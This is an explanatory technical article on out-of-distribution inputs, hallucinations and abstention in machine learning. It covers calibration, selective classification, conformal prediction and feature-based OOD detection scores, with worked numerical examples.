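# Out-of-distribution inputs and hallucinations as failure categories: definitions, detection and abstention

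## Unfamiliar inputs, false statements and the decision to abstain

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution that produced a system's training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a program trained on handwritten digits. Strictly speaking, it is a hazard rather than a failure, since the system may still handle it correctly. A hallucination is a claim in a model's output that is false or unsupported according to a stated reference, such as a source document or the facts of the world. For both, developers often have the system abstain, which means it withholds the answer, replies "I don't know", or passes the case to a person or a fallback system.

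### A runway in fog and a date of birth

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a program that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and specified clear daylight as a condition for its use. Then they added artificial fog to test images. Fog changes how the image looks but not where the runway is, so it is an example of covariate shift, a change in the appearance of inputs that leaves the correct answers the same. (The shoe among the digits is an example of semantic shift, in which the correct label for an input is not one the model can give.) They placed a monitor in front of the runway detector. The monitor is a small separate program that measures the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are)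 and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a day and month only if the model knew it. On three attempts in May 2025, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The problem persists in later models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none abstained.

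### Distributions, confidence and calibration

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which statisticians treat as draws from a probability distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible input. The runway detector's training distribution is the process that produced its images, with their particular runways, approach angles and lighting. Nobody can write this distribution down, so engineers must infer from the training images whether a new image could plausibly have come from the same source. Researchers disagree about what that means for a single image.

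Most classifiers also supply a confidence along with each answer. The network computes one raw number z for each label it can give, and a formula called the softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The confidence is the largest of the resulting probabilities. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels give a confidence of 0.67, and doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.87, because the exponential function magnifies differences. The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the available labels, with no share for "none of these", so an input that belongs to none of the labels still has the full 100% divided among them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence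 of 91%.

A language model uses the softmax to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. This measures how likely the exact wording is, so a true answer can get a low probability because it could be phrased in many ways.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) check this by grouping a model's predictions by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. About 30% of the predictions made with 30% confidence should be correct. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size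 of each group. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 5 points.

Good calibration does not guarantee that confidence is useful for abstaining. A model that is right on 80% of inputs and assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint of which answers to withhold. Confidence can also be useful for abstaining when it is poorly calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel found confidence values that were far too high to take at face value but tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so their ranking could still help decide which answers to withhold.

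A detector only needs to rank inputs or outputs. It ranks them by a score, a number it computes for each one, such as confidence or the brightness of an image. The threshold is the score at which the system switches from answering to abstaining. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and is meant to lower selective risk, the error rate on the inputs it answers.

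### Four parts of a usable category

A failure category can guide a working system only if someone has specified a reference for judging the input or claim, a score, a threshold on that score, and an action for the system to take once the score crosses the threshold. Out-of-distribution inputs and hallucinations differ in how fully these have been specified.

| Part | Runway image in fog | Birthday question |
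|---|---|---|
| Reference | The training images | Kalai's actual date of birth |
| Score | Where each of the four image properties falls within its range in the training images | None specified; agreement among repeated answers would be one candidate |
| Threshold | A cut-off at the extremes of each range, for example 1% | "If you know", with no number attached |
| Action | Reject the image before the runway detector processes it | Withhold the date |

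The runway column is complete. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to each property over all the training images and cut off its extreme ends, so they could judge any new image by comparing its values with the cutoffs. The birthday column lacks a threshold and a score. The request implied an action, but "know" could mean 51% sure or 99% sure, and nobody had attached a score to compare with either figure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, for example with a rule that makes guessing worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right.

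Checking whether answers agree could close the second gap. A system that asked the model three times and replied only if two dates matched would have abstained here. But it would have accepted 3 July, which is just as wrong, if the model had given that date every time. This weakness arises because the system has no reference to check against when it answers. The runway monitor carries a summary of its reference, whereas a system that could look up Kalai's date of birth would not need to guess. The system's score therefore has to stand in for a fact it can't look up, and how well a given score does this has to be tested by experiment.

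The reference an answer is judged against also determines whether it counts as a failure. If the model had been summarising a document that gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, that date would be faithful to the document but factually wrong.

### Where the ideas came from

The field took the idea of abstention from pattern recognition, where it was called the reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957 and restates Chow's rule, under which a classifier rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived a general relation between the errors a system makes and the inputs it rejects.

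*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides later work by the reason for rejecting. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of the inputs, perhaps because two classes overlap there, and more training data may not help. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike anything in the training data. A novelty rejector needs only the input and the training data, so it can filter inputs before they reach the model, as the runway monitor does. Rejecting for ambiguity usually requires the model's output.

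OOD detection is closely related to novelty rejection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "OOD detection". Their simple method treats inputs with low softmax confidence as suspect. They used it on images, text and speech to find both OOD inputs and ordinary inputs that the classifier had got wrong. It worked well enough on both to become the standard baseline, but a low confidence value alone does not show which of the two problems caused it.

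"Hallucination" came into wider use in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) cites an earlier use for generated text, from 2017. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the word spread to statements that are wrong about the world as language models took on open questions with no source text to be faithful to, and rival definitions now coexist.

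Translation researchers also linked hallucination to unfamiliar input early on. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical text, then tested them on medical text and four other kinds, including law, film subtitles and the Koran. Native German speakers judged the output, and a translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. With standard training, 1–2% of the medical translations were hallucinations, compared with 33–35% of the others. For example, a German sentence warning against listening to those who deny the truth was translated as "Do not drive or use machines", a stock phrase from medicine leaflets.

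Unfamiliar input can cause hallucination, and Valdenegro-Toro lists the difficulty of detecting such input as one reason chatbots hallucinate. The two categories are still distinct. A model can give a false answer to a familiar kind of question. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the word has one. A model can also handle unfamiliar input correctly. In the heaviest fog that Dario and colleagues simulated, their runway detector was still correct on about 71% of the images. A filter that rejects unfamiliar inputs would accept the letter-counting question and discard many correct detections in the fog.

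### Good detectors and false alarms

Researchers compare detectors mostly by two numbers. The more common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positive cases that a detector catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that separates the cases perfectly gets 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but it doesn't show how a system will behave at the threshold its operator eventually picks.

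FPR (false positive rate) at 95% is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. "Positive" here means "accepted as in-distribution", so a false positive is an OOD input that the system accepts.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad mistakes on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and scored each input by how evenly the network spread its probability over the ten digits. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network's predictions for some garments were about as certain as those for clear digits.

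The rarity of OOD inputs causes more trouble than such slips. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its FPR at 95% is 10%, and its AUROC is about 0.98 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. It raises 585 alarms, 90 for OOD inputs and 495 for ordinary ones, so only 15% of the alarms are right. If half of the inputs were OOD, the same detector would raise 4,750 alarms, and 95% of them would be right. AUROC and FPR at 95% would be the same in both cases, because they are calculated from rates within each group and don't depend on the sizes of the groups.

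Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of this in the paper that set the pattern for later benchmarks. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are right and recall is the share of positive cases caught. Their digit classifier got only 1.7% of test images wrong. Its confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, was 48%. This means that about half of the alarms would be false, averaged over the possible levels of recall.

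Benchmarks can hide the effect because their designers choose the proportion of OOD inputs. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests added photographs of scenes to the inputs of a classifier for ten kinds of object, and these OOD images made up two thirds of the total. A system in an aircraft or a hospital will rarely receive a proportion close to that, and its operators may not know the true figure. If 1% of inputs were OOD, the detector in the example would have to cut its false flags from 5% of ordinary inputs to about 0.9%, without missing any more OOD inputs, for half of its alarms to be right.

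## Setting a confidence threshold

The right confidence threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a scoring rule in test questions that accounts for this difference. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the test designer picks t from 0 up to (but not including) 1. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in many school exams, so a guess can only help.

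### Why answering pays above t

Abstaining always scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by the positive number 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t. If the penalty for a wrong answer is k points, the threshold is k/(1 + k). For example, if a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

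Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain inputs is the same rule in different units. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) restates the model behind it, in which each abstention has a fixed penalty a. If an error has a penalty of 1 and a right answer has none, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. This is lower than the penalty for abstaining when p is greater than 1 − a, so setting a = 1 − t gives the threshold t again. At t = 0.75, the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error. Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, whereas a deployed system has only its own confidence to compare with t.

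It can also be hard to decide how much worse an error is than an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot, which can make a driving mistake or hand over to the driver unnecessarily. They fix the error rate that the operator will tolerate and then answer as many inputs as possible. Ruggieri and Pugnana also describe the reverse, which fixes the share of inputs to answer and minimises the errors among them. That would suit a clinic whose doctors can review only a certain number of rejected cases a day.

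### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair of functions. The classifier f supplies an answer for each input x, and the selection function g returns 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. In most systems g(x) is 1 when the confidence reaches the threshold. With E for the average over the input distribution, and a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, the two measures of performance are:

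coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage

Plotting selective risk against coverage at each threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows every trade-off available with a given score.

Suppose a system is asked 1,000 questions, and its confidence takes four values, all perfectly calibrated. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the system answers the questions in that row and all rows above it.

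| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0.75 | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 320 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 60 | 70% | 11.4% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 80 | −120 | 90% | 17.8% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 70 | −180 | 100% | 23.0% |

At t = 0.75 an error loses 3 points, so the system should answer the top two bands, which scores 380 points in total. Answering everything would score 80, and answering only the top band would score 320. The selective risk at the best threshold is 11.4%. A threshold of 0.75 limits the risk of the least certain answer to 25%, and selective risk is lower because it is an average that includes much safer answers.

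Suppose the system is overconfident in the second band and is right on 65% of those questions instead of 80%. It still answers them because it still reports a confidence of 0.80. It gets 195 right and 105 wrong, so the band loses 120 points instead of gaining the 60 expected at 80% accuracy. The total falls to 200, and the system would have scored higher by answering only the top band.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

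Engineers look for such errors with a reliability diagram, which plots each confidence group's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every group on the diagonal, and overconfident groups fall below it. The expected calibration error can understate a serious problem. In the example, the only gap is 15 points in a group that holds 30% of the questions, so the expected calibration error is 4.5 points. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, is 15 points. The gap near the threshold matters most for a decision about abstaining.

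Errors of that size are common. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 19 combinations of network and dataset and found expected calibration errors typically between 4% and 10%. Larger networks tended to be more accurate but less well calibrated. The paper's explanation is that a large network can learn to classify almost all of its training examples correctly, and can then improve its training score only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse.

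The paper recommends temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The labels keep the same order, so the classifier's answers don't change.

Engineers choose T using labelled examples that the network did not train on. They pick the value that minimises the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This penalises confident errors heavily. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the best temperature, the average penalty equals what it would be on average if the model's probabilities were correct. They also note that if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, minimising the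 penalty pushes T towards zero and confidence towards 100%. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error in 18 of Guo and colleagues' 19 tests. The largest initial error, 16.5%, was in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. A method that fitted about 10,000 numbers instead of one raised the same network's error to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

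However, a single temperature cannot correct one band and leave the others unchanged, as the example requires. Histogram binning can, because it replaces the confidence in each band with the accuracy measured there on held-out data. It would change the second band's confidence to 0.65, so the system would abstain.

Mattei and Loureiro, drawing on work from 2025, report that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text. Later training by reinforcement learning worsens their calibration, and so does having the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

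### Why calibration does not fix ranking

Calibration changes the confidence values of predictions, but abstention also depends on how those values rank the predictions. If calibration corrects every value but keeps the order the same, the 70% of inputs with the highest confidence are the same inputs as before, with the same errors, so the risk-coverage curve does not change.

Temperature scaling comes close to this case, but it can reorder inputs a little because confidence depends on all of the raw numbers, not only the largest. Raw numbers of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and raw numbers of 1, 0 and −10 give 0.73. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.58 and 0.62, so the second input ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find that such reordering brings only modest gains. They also advise against histogram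 binning for abstention because it gives every input in a band the same value, which discards any useful order within the band.

A system can be compared with a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer before every wrong one. The system in the worked example gets 770 of 1,000 questions right, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 77% of them without an error, but its actual selective risk at 70% coverage is 11.4%. Poor ranking can cause such a gap, and so can inputs that are ambiguous even to an ideal classifier or a model that is too weak for its task.

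The experiments used three networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap to the perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The average can reorder inputs because it adds information about how much the networks disagree.

Confidence values must be well calibrated near the threshold t if an operator calculates t from a cost. If the operator instead chooses t by counting errors on held-out data, the values only need to rank correct answers above wrong ones, because the count directly measures the errors at each threshold.

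### Selection with guaranteed risk

A threshold that produced a 1% error rate on held-out data may have done so by chance, especially if it was the best of many tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, accounts for both chance and the number of thresholds tried. The operator supplies a target error rate r and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail.

The procedure sorts the held-out examples by confidence and starts with a threshold near the middle. It counts the errors k among the m examples that this threshold accepts, and then calculates an upper limit b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which seeing k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

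Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. If b is below r, the procedure tries a laxer threshold; otherwise it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the range. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 steps, so the procedure divides δ by 13 to keep the chance of any limit being wrong below δ.

The upper limit on the true error rate depends strongly on the amount of data. For a single threshold and δ = 0.001, finding no errors in 100 accepted examples shows only that the true error rate is probably below 6.7%. Finding none in 1,000 lowers the limit to 0.7%.

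Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, their network classified about 93.5% of images correctly. With a target of 1% errors, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, it answered only 21.3% of the images with a target of 2%, and 59.5% with a target of 10%. In every run they report, the error rate on the test images stayed below the calculated limit.

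A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the limit, but it can make the target unreachable or force the system to abstain on most inputs. *SIFT* (2026), which applies the procedure to a detector that checks language models' written reasoning, states the condition that at least one candidate threshold must meet the target. The procedure also requires the held-out examples to be drawn independently from the distribution that the system will face in use.

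### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Researchers call this probability "coverage", but in selective classification the same word means the share of inputs that the classifier answers.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the split version, so named because it divides the labelled data into two parts:

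1. Train a model on the first part.
2. For each of the n examples in the second part, the calibration set, compute a score that is high when the correct label looks unlikely to the model. For a classifier, 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label will do.
3. Choose α, the share of sets that may miss the correct label. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
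4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is at most q.

Suppose a calibration set of nine examples gives scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the system includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. An input with label probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gets a set with one label. An input with 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 gets two labels, and one with 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29 gets none.

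If the new example is of the same kind as the nine calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It lands in one of the first eight places with probability 8/10, and in those cases the set includes the correct label. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even for a bad model, though the sets will be larger.

The 1 in n + 1 stands for the new example, and it matters when data are scarce. With nine examples and α = 0.05, the formula gives position 10, but the list has only nine scores. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) handles this by adding an infinite score to the list, so q becomes infinite and the set contains every label.

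A system can use these sets to abstain by answering only when the set holds exactly one label. The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it does not carry over to those answers. Suppose that 50 out of 100 inputs get two labels, always including the right one, and the other 50 get a single label, which is right 30 times. The sets contain the correct label 80% of the time, which meets an 80% guarantee, but 40% of the answers the system gives are wrong.

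Another option is conformal risk control, which replaces "misses the correct label" with any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the operator changes a setting (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026). It then picks the setting that keeps the expected loss below α. A loss that penalised both errors and abstentions would bring the method closer to selective prediction.

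### Exchangeability and shifting data

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely, so knowing that an example came last gives no information about it. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed collection.

Deployment often breaks this assumption. Suppose all nine calibration images show clear daylight and the new one shows fog. Fog tends to lower the probability that the model gives the correct label, so the new score is more likely to be among the highest. If it is one of the two highest half the time, the sets contain the correct label 50% of the time instead of 80%. The output doesn't show this drop, because the system calculates q from the daylight images alone. Selection with guaranteed risk fails in the same way, since its error count also comes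 from daylight images.

One repair gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each example by a likelihood ratio, the probability density of its input in deployment divided by the density in training. Suppose the examples with scores of 0.60 and 0.90 showed haze, and haze becomes three times as common relative to clear air. Each hazy example then gets a weight of 3 and each clear one a weight of 1. A new hazy input also gets a weight of 3, which brings the total to 16. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 80% of the total, or 12.8. The seven clear examples contribute 7, the first hazy one raises this to 10, and the second raises it to 13. The threshold q therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The system now includes any label with a probability of at least 0.10,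 so its sets grow.

According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), this repair requires a true covariate shift, with the correct answers unchanged, and a likelihood ratio that is known or well approximated. The 2019 paper estimated the ratio from unlabelled deployment inputs and still got correct results, but its example had few input variables, whereas an image has thousands. *JAWS* (2022) adds that deployment inputs must fall where training inputs could also have occurred. The method can therefore adjust for more haze if the calibration set contains some, but if fog never occurs in training, the ratio for a foggy image is undefined because its denominator is zero. A picture of a shoe shown to a digit classifier also falls outside the training range, and none of the available labels is correct for it.

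Adaptive methods change the threshold during use instead. In the simplest form, the threshold becomes stricter after an error and looser after a run of correct answers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a hard version of the problem, in which the system abstains by saying "I don't know" and learns from partial feedback instead of a full set of labelled examples. Adaptive methods avoid estimating a likelihood ratio, but they need feedback on whether the system's answers were correct, and errors may accumulate before the threshold adjusts.

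Operators without such feedback can at least watch for a shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calculates a lower limit on the share of inputs that a selective classifier should accept if the data have not changed. If the classifier accepts less than this share of a window of recent inputs, the distribution has probably shifted. The check needs no labels during use, but it would miss a shift that leaves the network just as confident as before.

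*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that guaranteeing low error under arbitrary shifts requires either making assumptions about the structure of the problem or letting the method abstain. According to the paper, work from 2020 showed that abstention is enough to get around those results.

### Tuning a threshold for unknown threats

Engineers who cannot predict how the data will shift might still tune the threshold on examples of things that could go wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps. The study used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers), with two networks per dataset and four monitoring methods per network, for a total of 24 monitors. Each monitor had to reject images that its network misclassified, whether or not they resembled the training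 data.

The researchers exposed every monitor to nine threats, one at a time. Three were datasets with unfamiliar classes, three were changes in image quality (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three were adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate alterations designed to cause errors. For each threat they tuned the threshold on four different sets of examples:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would face;
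- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine.

They then tested each threshold on fresh ordinary images mixed with fresh examples of the threat.

Tuning also requires a definition of a good threshold. The researchers first used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the network's errors as the positive cases. In 116 of 864 trials, the resulting threshold rejected everything. They replaced this measure with two alternatives. One was the F1 score after duplicating examples until errors and correct answers were roughly balanced. The other was the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Monitors tuned with the balanced F1 score were stricter, catching more errors but accepting fewer correct answers than those tuned with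 the g-mean.

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best results, and examples of other threats were a poor substitute. With the g-mean, adding those examples to the ordinary images made the thresholds worse. With the balanced F1 score, adding them helped, but the best version of that approach was still no better on one overall measure, and worse on the other, than using the g-mean with ordinary images alone. Once the tuning set included the eight other threats, adding the correct one made no significant difference, apparently because the others diluted it.

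An adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier shows how large the effect can be, though the researchers picked this case because the tuning sets led to especially different results. They used the g-mean to set all three thresholds.

| Tuning set | Errors rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary images and this attack | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | 61.3% | 84.3% |

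The monitor's AUROC was 0.85 in all three rows. Dang and colleagues attribute the last row to the variety of the other threats. Some of those threats produced images that the monitor scored as very unusual but the network still classified correctly. Tuning loosened the threshold to avoid rejecting these images, and the monitor then accepted many of the attack images.

The study also tested the common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. This did worse than tuning with the g-mean on both overall measures and caught fewer errors, though it raised fewer false alarms. The advice to use ordinary images and the g-mean therefore suits systems where frequent abstention is acceptable. The g-mean gives equal weight to errors caught and correct answers kept, however rare errors are, and in the first row of the table, tuning with it rejects almost a third of the correct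 answers. An operator who has specified how serious each kind of mistake is would often choose a different threshold.

### When the ranking itself breaks down

Moving a threshold helps only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones after the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-10 images with increasing levels of artificial corruption, and on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital than the training images. As the shift grew stronger, the classifiers fell further short of ranking every right answer above every wrong one. Confident errors became more common among the accepted answers, so a stricter threshold removed fewer of the mistakes.

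Missing information causes a related problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos with only a third as many frames. A stricter threshold still gave fewer errors, but the model's confidence shifted only modestly even though it had far less evidence. A threshold chosen with all the frames would let through many answers that the remaining frames could not support. The paper proposes making the decision to answer depend on the available evidence as well as on confidence.

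A guarantee that survives the shift may still be of little use. The 2026 benchmark on engineering regression notes that intervals can become too wide to inform a decision, and recommends abstaining when they do. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead tries to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. It treats the decision to answer as a statistical test of whether the model is right or wrong. The best score for this test is the probability of the evidence if the model is right, divided by its probability if the model is wrong. The paper's practical scores combine the classifier's raw outputs with the input's distance from the training data, and they performed better under covariate shift.

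## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

An image classifier turns an image into an answer in three steps. ResNet-50, a widely used network, takes in about 150,000 pixel values and reduces them to 2,048 numbers called features, which summarise what the image contains. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each label, which gives the raw numbers z that go into the softmax. Researchers call these numbers logits. If h stands for the features, W and b for the numbers learned by the final layer, and p for the softmax probabilities, the path is:

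image x → features h → logits z = Wh + b → probabilities p

Most OOD detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier without changing it. They differ mainly in which stage of the classifier's computation they use for the score. Each step from the image to the output probabilities can discard information about the image but cannot add any, so a detector that uses only the probabilities has the least information available.

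### Confidence, maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the softmax confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability. Another score, the maximum logit, skips the softmax and takes the largest logit. The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, and combines all the logits:

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

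An input with high energy counts as OOD. The negative of the energy, called log-sum-exp, is easier to compare with the other two scores because, like them, it should be higher for familiar inputs.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 5 | 5.02 |
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.98 | 10 | 10.02 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 6.10 |

The top two rows have the same confidence because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and adding 5 to all of them leaves the differences unchanged. In the bottom row, three labels fit equally well. The confidence is low, but log-sum-exp is higher than in the top row because every strong label adds to the sum. A detector based on confidence would therefore tend to flag a familiar object that resembles several labels, while one based on energy would tend to accept it. Accepting such inputs helps an operator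 who wants to catch unfamiliar inputs, but not one who wants to catch likely errors.

One equation links the three scores:

log(confidence) = maximum logit − log-sum-exp

Liu and colleagues use it to explain why confidence is a poor OOD score. Both terms on the right tend to be high for familiar inputs, so much of the signal cancels out. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.00 and a photographed house number 0.99, but their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, switching from confidence to energy cut the average FPR at 95% from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, so the benefit depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

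The paper also argues that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. This argument is incomplete because the usual training penalty, −log of the probability given to the correct label, does not directly push energy down (or log-sum-exp up). The penalty is identical for logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5). Training can still lower energy indirectly, since moving the logits from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1) raises log-sum-exp from 1.10 to 2.09 because the largest logit dominates the sum. But the penalty does not constrain the energy of inputs that the network never trained on.

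These scores need only the classifier's outputs and take almost no extra time. An older method, ODIN, takes longer. It divides the logits by a high temperature and slightly alters the pixels to raise the confidence, which requires a gradient calculation and a second run of the classifier. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies traced ODIN's success mainly to the temperature, which brings the score closer to the logits. At a high temperature, confidence ranks inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. This gap is 3 for both the logits (5, 1, 0) and the logits (10, 6, 5), so ODIN's temperature cannot separate them.

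### Distances between features

Another approach is to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat as the standard example of a feature-based score:

d² = the smallest value, over all labels c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

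Here μ_c is the average of the training features for label c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies within a label and how the features vary together. To fit the detector, engineers run the training images through the network once, then compute an average for each label and a single Σ shared by all labels. A new input's OOD score is its distance to the nearest average, measured this way.

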